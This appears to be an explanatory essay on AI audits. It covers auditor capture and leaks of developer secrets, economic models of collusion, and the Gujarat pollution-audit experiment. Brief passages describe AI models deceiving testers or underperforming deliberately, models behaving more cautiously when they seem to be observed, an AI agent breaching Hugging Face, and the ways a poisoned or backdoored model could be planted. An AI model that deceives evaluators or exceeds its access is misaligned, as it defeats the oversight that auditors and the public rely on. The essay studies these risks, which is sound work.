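# Protecting AI auditors from capture and developers' secrets from leaks

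## What AI auditors are given access to, and the two ways it can go wrong

In an AI audit, an outside body checks an AI company's claims about the safety and security of its systems, such as a claim that its newest model gives no real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The auditor also checks whether the company follows its own safety policies and the laws and standards that bind it. In its definition of an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary subscription may learn a good deal but is not auditing the company that made it.

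This kind of access carries two risks. The first is capture, in which an auditor who works among the staff of the developer (the company being audited) and depends on their cooperation comes to serve the developer. The second is a leak, in which the developer's secrets get out through the auditor.

Both risks stayed largely theoretical until 2026 because few developers had given outsiders enough access for either to arise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that on 12 September of that year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators among their staff, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do so. Companies then promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, as *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. By November, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators written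 into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### Who the auditors are

Much of the early work came from small research organisations. METR, a non-profit, measures how much an AI system can do on its own and reviews the risk reports that developers write. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Governments also have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

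Large commercial firms are now starting to evaluate AI too. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it sees firsthand how customers use the models and presumably has an interest in their continued use.

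There are so few AI auditors that different developers use the same ones. METR has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI included METR and Apollo Research among the four assessors it signed in November 2026. METR, a non-profit, may therefore hold unpublished information about two direct rivals.

Many of these bodies call themselves evaluators or assessors. They act as auditors when they check a developer's safety or security claims, but they also do other work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Supplying staff is closer to contract work than to auditing, and an organisation that does a lot of it has a commercial reason to keep the developer happy.

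### Why the public record is not enough

Developers already publish a fair amount of information, notably the "system cards" that describe a new model and the tests it went through. Brundage and colleagues give four reasons why outsiders can establish little from this material, and will probably establish less over time. A developer may use a dangerous system only inside the company, or offer a version with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and people testing the public product would see neither. The developer may withhold details of a safeguard because publishing them would help people break it. Systems are also becoming so complicated that it is hard to tell from a final answer how the system produced it. Finally, a model may deceive its testers or perform below its real ability.

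Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found a mild version of that last problem in August 2026. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, they gave models the same tasks but varied who the user was said to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when users were presented as AI lab employees.

It also matters when auditors get access. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, where the trouble arose much earlier in development.

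There is also some direct evidence that access changes auditors' conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed the auditors a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgment would have been hard to reach or defend from the public version alone.

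### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the London defence think tank RUSI, divide auditors' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model questions and read the answers, but gets only basic documentation. With grey-box access, the auditor may also be able to see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, read its raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering), or train it further on the auditor's own data. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model itself.

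The labels are not fully settled. Brundage and colleagues put access to chain of thought and word probabilities in the lowest of their four levels of assurance, alongside black-box access.

They also describe only access to the model itself. An auditor could have the weights without seeing any internal documents, or interview employees without having the weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily." Deep access therefore means any access beyond the public product, including access to staff and internal documents.

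Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels cover both sides. At the lowest, a team spends a few weeks to a few months with the model and some documents, and mostly takes the company's word for the rest. This costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. It adds records of computing use, minutes of safety decisions and interviews across the company, which is enough to catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results but not a hidden training run. The two upper levels would give auditors access to every model and the relevant internal messages, and the highest would add unannounced inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible yet.

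### What deep access exposes

Whatever helps an auditor tends to help somebody else too.

| What the auditor may see | Why an auditor wants it | What a rival, thief or hostile state could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To examine the model's inner workings | Run a full copy without paying to train it, and train the safeguards away |
| Power to alter the model or switch off its safeguards | To learn the worst it can do | Plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user, or use the unguarded model for attacks |
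| Raw reasoning and word probabilities | To see how the model reached an answer | Train an imitation on them, or work out how to word a request that gets past a refusal |
| Architecture and training methods | To judge what behaviour the training could have produced | Rebuild the model's abilities without stealing a single file |
| Training data | To check claims about what went into the model | Copy the recipe, or slip poisoned text into the next round |
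| Test results and threat models | To see whether the developer reported its tests fairly | Find known weak points and attacks the developer has not planned for |
| Incident records and decision logs | To see what the company does when something fails | Repeat an attack that worked, or embarrass the company at a chosen moment |
| Release dates | To know which model needs checking, and by when | Time a competing launch, or trade shares ahead of the news |

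Hurel and colleagues rated most of these dangers with the help of 39 experts, in a project supported by Google, which is also a developer. They call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. They rated the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous kind of access. They rated access to test results among the least dangerous overall, but the risk of exposing those results by accident as high. Their ratings matrix omits release dates and incident records, probably because it covers the security of models rather than commercial secrets such as release dates.

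Secrets also differ in how long they stay sensitive and how easily they leak. A release date has no value as a secret after the release, but a developer can't recover a leaked copy of the weights. The weights are an enormous file, though, and a developer can restrict access to the file and monitor it for copying. A training method may fit in two sentences, and no security measure can stop an auditor who has understood it from leaving with that knowledge.

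### Capture

An auditor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the company it checks. This can happen without any payment, and unlike the parties to a bribe, a captured auditor may sincerely believe it is independent. Chiodo describes how this could happen at an AI company: the auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both are making predictions, and neither points to an AI auditor that has been captured. The material pressure is easier to document. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on the goodwill of companies for access and sometimes for funding.

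Collusion is narrower than capture. It is an explicit or tacit deal in which the auditor hides a bad finding in return for a benefit, such as a bribe or a renewed contract.

An auditor who makes honest mistakes will sometimes clear a bad system and sometimes condemn a good one, so over time honest error looks different from capture. Incompetence is harder to distinguish from capture, because an auditor who does not know where to look also writes one clean report after another. They can be told apart only when the incentives change, because a captured auditor starts to find faults once the client has nothing left to offer, while an incompetent one keeps missing them. A single lenient report is therefore weak evidence of capture. Useful evidence has to compare auditors under different arrangements for choosing, paying or checking them.

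Audits can become more lenient even if no auditor changes how it works. If ten honest auditors differ in strictness and the developer is allowed to choose among them, it can choose the most lenient. This is called auditor shopping, and its effect on the public is much the same as that of capture.

### Leaks

A leak occurs when information that an auditor received in confidence reaches someone with no right to it, or is used for a purpose other than the audit. The simplest form is careless exposure. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left a folder publicly accessible, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. They also count the leak of Meta's LLaMA as an accident. In 2023 Meta gave that model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta was certainly careless,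 but somebody must have decided to upload the files.

An intruder could steal a developer's secrets through its auditor. In 2025 attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to take large volumes of data from those companies. An auditor with a login to a developer's systems creates much the same risk, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have a large company's defences.

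In deliberate disclosure, the auditor or one member of the team gives the secret to a rival, a foreign government or a newspaper. In the closest case that Hurel and colleagues collected, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, not an auditor, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. An auditor who goes to the press because a developer is hiding a danger has also disclosed deliberately, though whether the law should protect that auditor is a separate question.

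An auditor can use a secret for gain without disclosing it, for example by buying shares before a launch or quietly applying a developer's training method in a later job. It can be hard for auditors to tell when they are crossing the line between using their experience and using a secret. Brundage and colleagues rightly count it as a benefit that auditors who work with several companies can spread good safety practice among them, but trade secrets can spread the same way.

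### How fear of leaks makes room for capture

Suppose a developer hires a five-person non-profit to check its claim that a new model does not evade monitoring. The developer's training method puts it months ahead of its rivals, and it fears the method will leak. So it withholds most of the training logs and insists on a contract that lets it remove material from the published report. In the few logs they receive, the auditors find signs that the method rewards concealment. The developer cuts this finding from the report on the grounds that it reveals proprietary information, which is true. The auditors could protest, but the contract covers only this model, the next is due in spring, and the developer doesn't have to hire them again. Their published report mentions only "some remaining uncertainty". No one has paid a bribe, but readers can't tell whether the cut protected a secret or hid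 a finding.

Redactions have already been heavy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the auditors freely gave their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. METR did have the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards is still wary and expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

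Guarding against capture can make leaks more likely. Having a second team repeat part of the work, or changing auditors every few years, increases the number of people who know the developer's secrets and the number of places they can be stolen from. Hurel and colleagues report that developers already restrict access because of security concerns. Each additional auditor gives developers a defensible reason to restrict it further.

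## Economic models of collusion and leaks

The amount and kind of protection an AI audit needs depend partly on how much a developer can offer an auditor, how likely a second inspection is to expose a hidden finding, and how many people learn a secret. Economists have modelled dishonest inspectors since the 1970s, usually police, regulators or credit-rating agencies. Most of their reasoning applies to AI auditors, though some of their assumptions fit badly.

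### Principal, supervisor and agent

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole described an organisation with three parties. A principal wants to know something about an agent but lacks the time or skill to find out, so it employs a supervisor, who sometimes discovers the truth. The agent may want to hide the truth from the principal, and can make a secret deal with the supervisor. In an AI audit, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the principal is whoever relies on the report, such as a regulator, an insurer or the public.

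*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) uses this structure to study capture. The agent is a monopoly that knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. The supervisor is a regulatory agency that discovers the truth with some fixed probability, and the principal is the US Congress. If Congress learns that the technology is cheap, it can pay the firm less. If it doesn't learn this, the firm keeps the difference as profit. The agency can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it, so the firm has a reason to bribe the agency only after the agency has found that the technology is cheap.

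If bribery were impossible, Congress could get honest reports by paying the agency a flat salary. When bribery is possible, Congress has to pay the agency extra for a report that hurts the firm. Congress can also make the firm's profit depend less on the agency's report. In the model, this means giving the firm a weaker incentive to cut its costs, so the threat of collusion leaves society worse off even when nobody takes a bribe. An AI regulator could similarly lower the stakes of a bad finding by attaching graded consequences to it, such as a two-week delay and an extra safeguard instead of a cancelled release.

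### The condition for honest reporting

Suppose an auditor has found something bad and is deciding whether to report it. If it reports, it receives its normal fee plus any reward for the finding, *R*. If it hides the finding, it receives the same fee plus whatever the developer can pass to it, *B*. But there is a chance *q* that a back-check (a second, independent inspection) exposes the omission, and then the auditor pays a penalty *P*. On average, hiding the finding therefore costs it *q* times *P*. The fee is the same in both cases and cancels out, so honesty pays at least as well as concealment when

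*R* + *qP* ≥ *B*

Laffont and Tirole's own condition has no back-check, so the reward alone has to deter collusion. They also cap *B*, because a bribe exposes both sides to prosecution and gifts such as expensive dinners are worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. If a firm has to spend $1.25 to give the agency $1 worth of benefit, a firm with $10 million at stake will pass on at most $8 million (these figures, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented).

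### When the bribe is a renewed contract

An AI developer can influence an auditor through the prospect of contract renewal, without paying a bribe. For example, an audit contract might leave a small auditor $400,000 a year better off than its next-best work would, making a three-year renewal worth $1.2 million. If the auditor expects a 90% chance of renewal after a clean report and a 30% chance after a bad one, hiding a bad finding is worth 60% of $1.2 million, or $720,000. If a back-check has a 10% chance of exposing the omission, and exposure would cost the auditor $3 million in lost accreditation and other clients, the expected penalty is $300,000. With no reward for reporting bad findings, the auditor can expect to be $420,000 better off by hiding this one.

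Raising the chance of detection to 24% would close that gap, as would narrowing the difference in renewal chances from 60 percentage points to 25. If somebody other than the developer assigned the auditor, the difference could fall to zero, and colluding would no longer improve the auditor's chance of renewal. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested changes of this kind. A penalty of $7.2 million would also satisfy the condition in theory, but a small non-profit can't pay that, and raising a penalty beyond the point of bankruptcy adds no deterrence. A reward of $420,000 may lead an auditor to reach alarming conclusions too easily. Laffont and Tirole assume that the supervisor can't invent evidence, but many findings about AI systems rest on judgement.

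A renewal also costs the developer less than any bribe in the model, because the developer has to hire an auditor anyway and pays nothing extra to choose a friendly one. No one has to make an offer either, since the auditor only has to notice which of its competitors get hired again.

Refusing a developer's money does not fully remove an auditor's financial reason to please it. Suppose donors support a non-profit auditor largely because it has access to unreleased models, and losing that access would cost it $2 million in grants over two years. If an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $600,000, still twice the expected penalty above.

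*B* should also include the auditor's other business with the developer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI, which ranks models, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their systems. A company that sells a developer training data and then grades the result has a reason to design tests on which its customer does well. Owning shares in a developer creates a similar conflict without any deal between the two. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier AI companies. An expert with $2 million of a developer's stock who expects a bad finding to lower the share price by 5% would lose $100,000 by reporting it, even if nobody at the company knows about the shares.

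De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm might prefer promising regulators future jobs to paying them hidden bribes. Each hire is public, so current regulators can see that the firm keeps its unspoken promise to reward leniency. They also find that a blanket ban on later employment is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported. Such a rule could let an auditor who published serious criticisms join the developer immediately, but make one who cleared everything wait. Some experts could then still move from auditing to development, which matters in a field with few experts. However, somebody would have to judge which reports were tough, and auditors would have a reason to add some showy criticism before changing jobs.

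An auditor could agree not to look for problems, as well as hide those it finds. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can sometimes ignore this danger when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. Deep AI audits are expensive, so this exception may not apply to them. An auditor who never requests the training logs hides no evidence, and a back-checker will struggle to tell whether the omission was corrupt or lazy. The penalty therefore has to cover failure to do the agreed work as well as concealment.

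The value of *q* also depends on who carries out the back-check and with what tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who appoints and pays them, and observes that the auditee pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. It also considers whether the checker and the checked rely on the same AI model, since they may then miss the same faults. The same concern applies to two audit teams that both use AI to read a developer's records. If each team misses a given fault 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when their misses are independent, but 12% of the time when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. An organisation could therefore pay for a second inspection and get much less deterrence than it expects.

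### Paying auditors more than they could earn elsewhere

Dismissal from a well-paid job can serve as a penalty instead of a fine. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those caught taking bribes. Economists now call this premium an efficiency wage. Enforcers who take bribes risk losing the premium, so the premium multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be at least as large as the bribe. If a developer can offer an individual auditor favours worth $40,000, the premium must be $200,000 when the chance of detection is 20%, and $400,000 when it is 10%.

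This method is awkward to apply in AI because developers pay researchers far more than non-profits can. A developer might be willing to hire an auditor who was dismissed for leniency, and the auditor would then earn more than before. The premium would therefore have to be added to the salary a developer would pay, not to the salary at another non-profit.

Who pays the premium also matters. A generous fee from the developer gives the auditor more to lose by displeasing the developer, which strengthens the incentive to collude. A premium from a public fund or a professional body works as Becker and Stigler intended, because the auditor keeps it by being honest.

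Enforcers also become cheaper to bribe when they are about to leave, because they have few future premiums to lose. One of Becker and Stigler's solutions was a bond that enforcers post when they start and get back, in effect as a pension, if they retire with a clean record. Short fixed terms increase the risk of bribery if the premium ends with the posting, because an auditor on a two-year term never has more than two years of premium to lose. A professional body that employs auditors for their whole careers and moves them between developers could keep paying the premium through every rotation.

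Becker and Stigler's other method gives enforcers a share of what the offender pays. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine, and an offender who stands to lose only the fine won't offer a larger one. But a damaging audit finding may stop a developer from releasing a model, and the lost revenue may be far more than a fine.

### Shopping among honest auditors

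In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled the financial counterpart of auditor shopping. They assume that credit-rating agencies make honest estimates with random error, and that a bond's issuer collects several ratings and publishes the most favourable. Although each agency's ratings are unbiased, the published ones are too high on average, so investors who don't allow for the selection pay too much. The bias is larger for more complex assets because honest raters disagree more about them.

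Suppose, for example, that a regulator requires extra safeguards for any AI model that scores 50 or more on some measure of danger, and a new model's true score is 52. Honest auditors' estimates follow a bell curve around the true score, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single auditor will put the model below 50 about 31% of the time. If the developer privately asks three auditors, the chance that at least one does so is about 67%, and the developer publishes only that estimate. For a simpler property that auditors can measure with a standard deviation of 1 point, asking three auditors produces an estimate below 50 only about 7% of the time. Measuring dangerous capabilities in AI systems is much closer to the first case.

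*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds raters who can misreport their own judgements. These raters have a reason to understate risk to win business, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between raters can then make the market less efficient, because an issuer who dislikes one rating can seek another. Ratings are also more inflated when more investors are trusting or when raters have less reputation to lose. A larger supply of AI auditors would relieve the shortage of skilled people, but while developers choose their own auditors, it would also make it easier to shop for a favourable audit.

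Bolton and colleagues would require the issuer to pay before the rater proposes a rating, so that the fee doesn't depend on whether the issuer likes the result, and would make every rating public. For AI, this would mean registering each audit when the developer commissions it and publishing all conclusions. A developer could still ask around informally about which auditors are strict, or read past reports and hire the most lenient auditor. Only taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would prevent this.

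Something close to shopping has already happened with AI leaderboards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before the release of Llama 4. Meta varied the product instead of the judge, but choosing the best of many noisy scores has the same statistical effect, though some of the variants may also have been better. The paper also simulates evaluators who depend on revenue from the companies they rate. Market concentration rose slightly when simple rules drove the simulation, by an amount that could easily be chance, and fell when language models drove it. We can't yet conclude much from this simulation about how capture would affect the AI market.

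### Secretly varied incentives

A principal can make bribery harder by making it difficult to guess how large a bribe a monitor will accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2017, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) models a monitor who loses a wage *w* if the principal catches a false report, which happens with probability *q*. The monitor accepts any bribe above *q* times *w*. An offender knows exactly what to offer if all monitors earn the same known wage, but if wages vary secretly, a low offer may reach a well-paid monitor, who refuses it and reports the offence.

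Suppose breaking a rule gains a company $60,000, a report costs it $100,000, and the principal catches 20% of false reports. If the company knows the wage, the principal must pay every monitor $300,000, because a 20% chance of losing that much makes $60,000 the smallest bribe a monitor would accept. If the principal instead secretly pays 60% of monitors $300,000 and puts no pay at risk for the other 40%, a token bribe works only on the 40%, and reports from the rest cost the company $60,000 on average. A bribe large enough to work on everyone also costs $60,000. Either way the company makes nothing from the offence, and the average wage falls from $300,000 to $180,000. Spreading wages over a whole range instead of two levels lowers the average to about $117,000. Ortner and Chassang likewise find savings of more than half in their simple case, under plausible assumptions.

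The principal can vary the chance of a back-check instead of the wage, which is easier to imagine for AI auditors. An independent body could tell each audit team privately how closely it will re-examine that team's work, so the developer would not know which team faced closer checks.

But the scheme fails if auditors can prove to the developer what incentives they face, for instance by showing it a letter that states them. The principal also has to stick to the announced odds. Monitors already differ privately in how much they mind lying, and Ortner and Chassang show that, for some distributions of this reluctance, added randomness makes bribery easier to arrange. The principal would therefore need to know something about its auditors' reluctance to lie before designing the lottery. With only a handful of AI auditors working repeatedly with the same developers, a developer might also learn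 over time which auditors lose little by being lenient.

Ortner and Chassang also warn that a new policy can reduce reported offences while actual offences rise, because more monitors stay silent. A run of clean AI audits after a reform could mean that companies are safer or that auditors are reporting less of what they find. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing report rates among monitors with different secret incentives under the same policy. If those with more to lose report more offences, some of the others are probably hiding them.

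### Capture without payment

All of these models assume that the auditor knows it has a bad finding and decides what to do with it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes influence that acts earlier, on what an inspector believes. James Kwak, a law professor, wanted to explain why US bank regulators had adopted so many of the banks' views before the crash of 2007–2009. Bribery explained little of it, and although many regulators later took jobs in finance, he thought many had sincerely come to believe that lightly regulated markets served the public.

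According to Kwak, regulators can be captured through identity, status and relationships. People trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those with prestige and dislike disappointing those they meet often. He tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau's team. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

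The experiments Kwak cites show that such loyalties form easily. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" based on a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. These were small decisions by people with no professional duty to be impartial, so they show that the tendencies exist but not how far they sway a trained auditor. Kwak accepts that it is usually impossible to prove that culture decided a particular policy, since a regulator who sides with industry can always give other reasons. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), adding that data on things like whose children go to school together are hard to find.

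The idea is still useful, because it explains how relying on the payment models could lead to the wrong safeguards. An auditor that reads a worrying log and accepts an engineer's friendly explanation isn't hiding a finding, because it doesn't think it has one. A larger reward for bad findings might make it look again, but neither a penalty for concealment nor an efficiency wage would give it a new reason to doubt the explanation. Kwak expects these influences to be strongest where the issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to analyze them, since people then fall back on whom they trust. Small audit teams that read a developer's records while working beside the developer's own experts are in that position.

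A back-check can still help if the second team doesn't share the first team's friendships and habits of thought. Rotation can also help, by ending relationships before they become too comfortable. Kwak's account also suggests recruiting people who see themselves as working for the public. He contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

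### Rotation and the chance of a leak

Rotating auditors more often raises the risk of a leak because more people learn the developer's secrets. Suppose a team of 8 audits one developer for ten years. With five-year terms, 16 people serve on the team, compared with 40 if terms last two years. If each person has a 0.5% chance of ever leaking a secret, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with five-year terms (1 − 0.995^16) and 18% with two-year terms (1 − 0.995^40).

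The 0.5% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.05%, the two chances are about 0.8% and 2%, so rotation hardly matters. At 2%, they are 28% and 55%, and few developers would agree to either.

The calculation also assumes that someone who stays two years is as likely to leak as someone who stays five. That is reasonable for a training method, which a person remembers after leaving, or for a spy who joins the team in order to steal. It is less reasonable for careless exposure, such as a lost laptop, where the risk grows with time on the job. If all the risk came from time on the job, rotation would not make a leak more likely, because both teams work the same 80 person-years. If half of the five-year auditor's risk is fixed at entry and half builds up evenly over the term, the chance of a leak under two-year terms is about 13% rather than 18%. A single break-in at the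 auditor's office may expose everything, however often the staff change.

Rotation can also be selective. Suppose two of the eight sign the verdict and the other six analyse the evidence. The table still uses the invented 0.5% lifetime risk for every person.

| Arrangement over ten years | People who learn the secret | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 serve five-year terms | 16 | 7.7% |
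| All 8 serve two-year terms | 40 | 18.2% |
| 2 signatories serve two-year terms, 6 analysts serve five-year terms | 22 | 10.4% |
| 2 signatories serve two-year terms, 6 analysts stay all ten years | 16 | 7.7% |
| All 8 serve two-year terms, but only 2 at a time may see a given secret | 10 | 4.9% |

Rotating only the signatories brings fresh judgement to the decision with little or no extra risk of a leak. But new signatories rely on what the long-serving analysts choose to show them, and those analysts may have grown close to the developer. Signatories would need the right to open the underlying records themselves.

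The last row uses compartments, in which only named people may see a given piece of information. With four compartments of two people each, the chance that a given secret leaks falls from 18% to about 5%. All 40 people still know something, so the chance that something leaks stays at 18%, but each leak exposes only a quarter of the material. Compartments can also weaken the audit. If one pair sees the training method and another sees the safety tests, nobody may notice that the method taught the model to pass the tests.

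Back-checks also make a leak more likely. Adding a second team of 4 on five-year terms raises the number of people from 16 to 24 and the chance of a leak from about 8% to 11%. A second team that works only on a sample of the evidence, on the developer's premises, would add less risk.

Whether shorter terms are worth it depends on how much capture they prevent and how bad each kind of failure would be. Moving everyone from five-year to two-year terms adds about 10.5 percentage points to the chance of a leak. If a leak and a captured audit would do equal harm, the shorter terms must cut the chance of capture by at least that much. If a leak would do a fifth of the harm, a cut of about 2 points is enough. Statistical studies of financial auditors have tried to measure the effect of rotation, but the relative harm is a matter of judgement. Developers and the public will judge it differently,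 because the developer bears most of the loss when a training method reaches a rival, while the public bears most of the loss when an auditor overlooks a dangerous model. Even a developer with nothing to hide will therefore tend to prefer longer terms and fewer back-checks than the public would, if it sets the rules for its own audit.

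## Experiments that changed who picks, pays and checks the auditor

If the economic models are right, auditors will report more honestly when their clients can't choose or reward them and when somebody is likely to check their work. The best tests of this come from factories in western India and town governments in Italy. In India, researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories. In Italy, the government changed them for most towns in stages, so economists could compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet.

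### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send the state regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

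In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit on average, and some reportedly paid less than half that. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

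The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made several changes at the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
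- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

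Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old rules. The regulator never saw the results and they did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler chimney), but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have made up figures that complied without looking too good. If plants had been aiming just below the limit to save money on cleaning equipment, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

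Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported readings within the limits 29 percentage points more often than back-checks did. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that helped run the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. Its size depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.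 They had good reasons to think those readings were real, but the evidence that plants polluted less is still weaker than the evidence that audit reports became more honest.

The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when it found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

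### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately. They also expected each change to work poorly alone, because a plant that can still choose its auditor will prefer a lenient one even if somebody else pays, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings.

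The accuracy bonus is easier to assess because it started a year later. Auditors then reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more pollution at plants under the new rules, while reports under the old rules hardly changed. The bonus probably caused this, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that affected only those plants could have contributed. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy by themselves. After a surprise visit to a plant under the old rules, its audit firm reported more accurately at such plants, apparently because it had learned that checks could happen there too.

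Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported readings within the limits 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the change can't have come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could spend that income on its audits under either set of rules.

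The higher fee alone was probably not enough. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than doing almost none of it, but the average fee rose by only 21,000. Many auditors would therefore have earned more by keeping the increase and inventing readings as before, unless they expected to lose future work if a back-check exposed them. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Both cases fit the honest-reporting condition that a penalty deters nobody without some chance of detection.

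Rotating auditors was also not enough to make audits reliable under the old Gujarat system. Plants had to change audit firms at least every three years, yet most reports of compliance with the particulate limit were false. Rotation may have prevented something worse, but the plant still chose and paid each new auditor, and nobody checked the auditor's work, so the incentives stayed much the same.

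### What Gujarat kept

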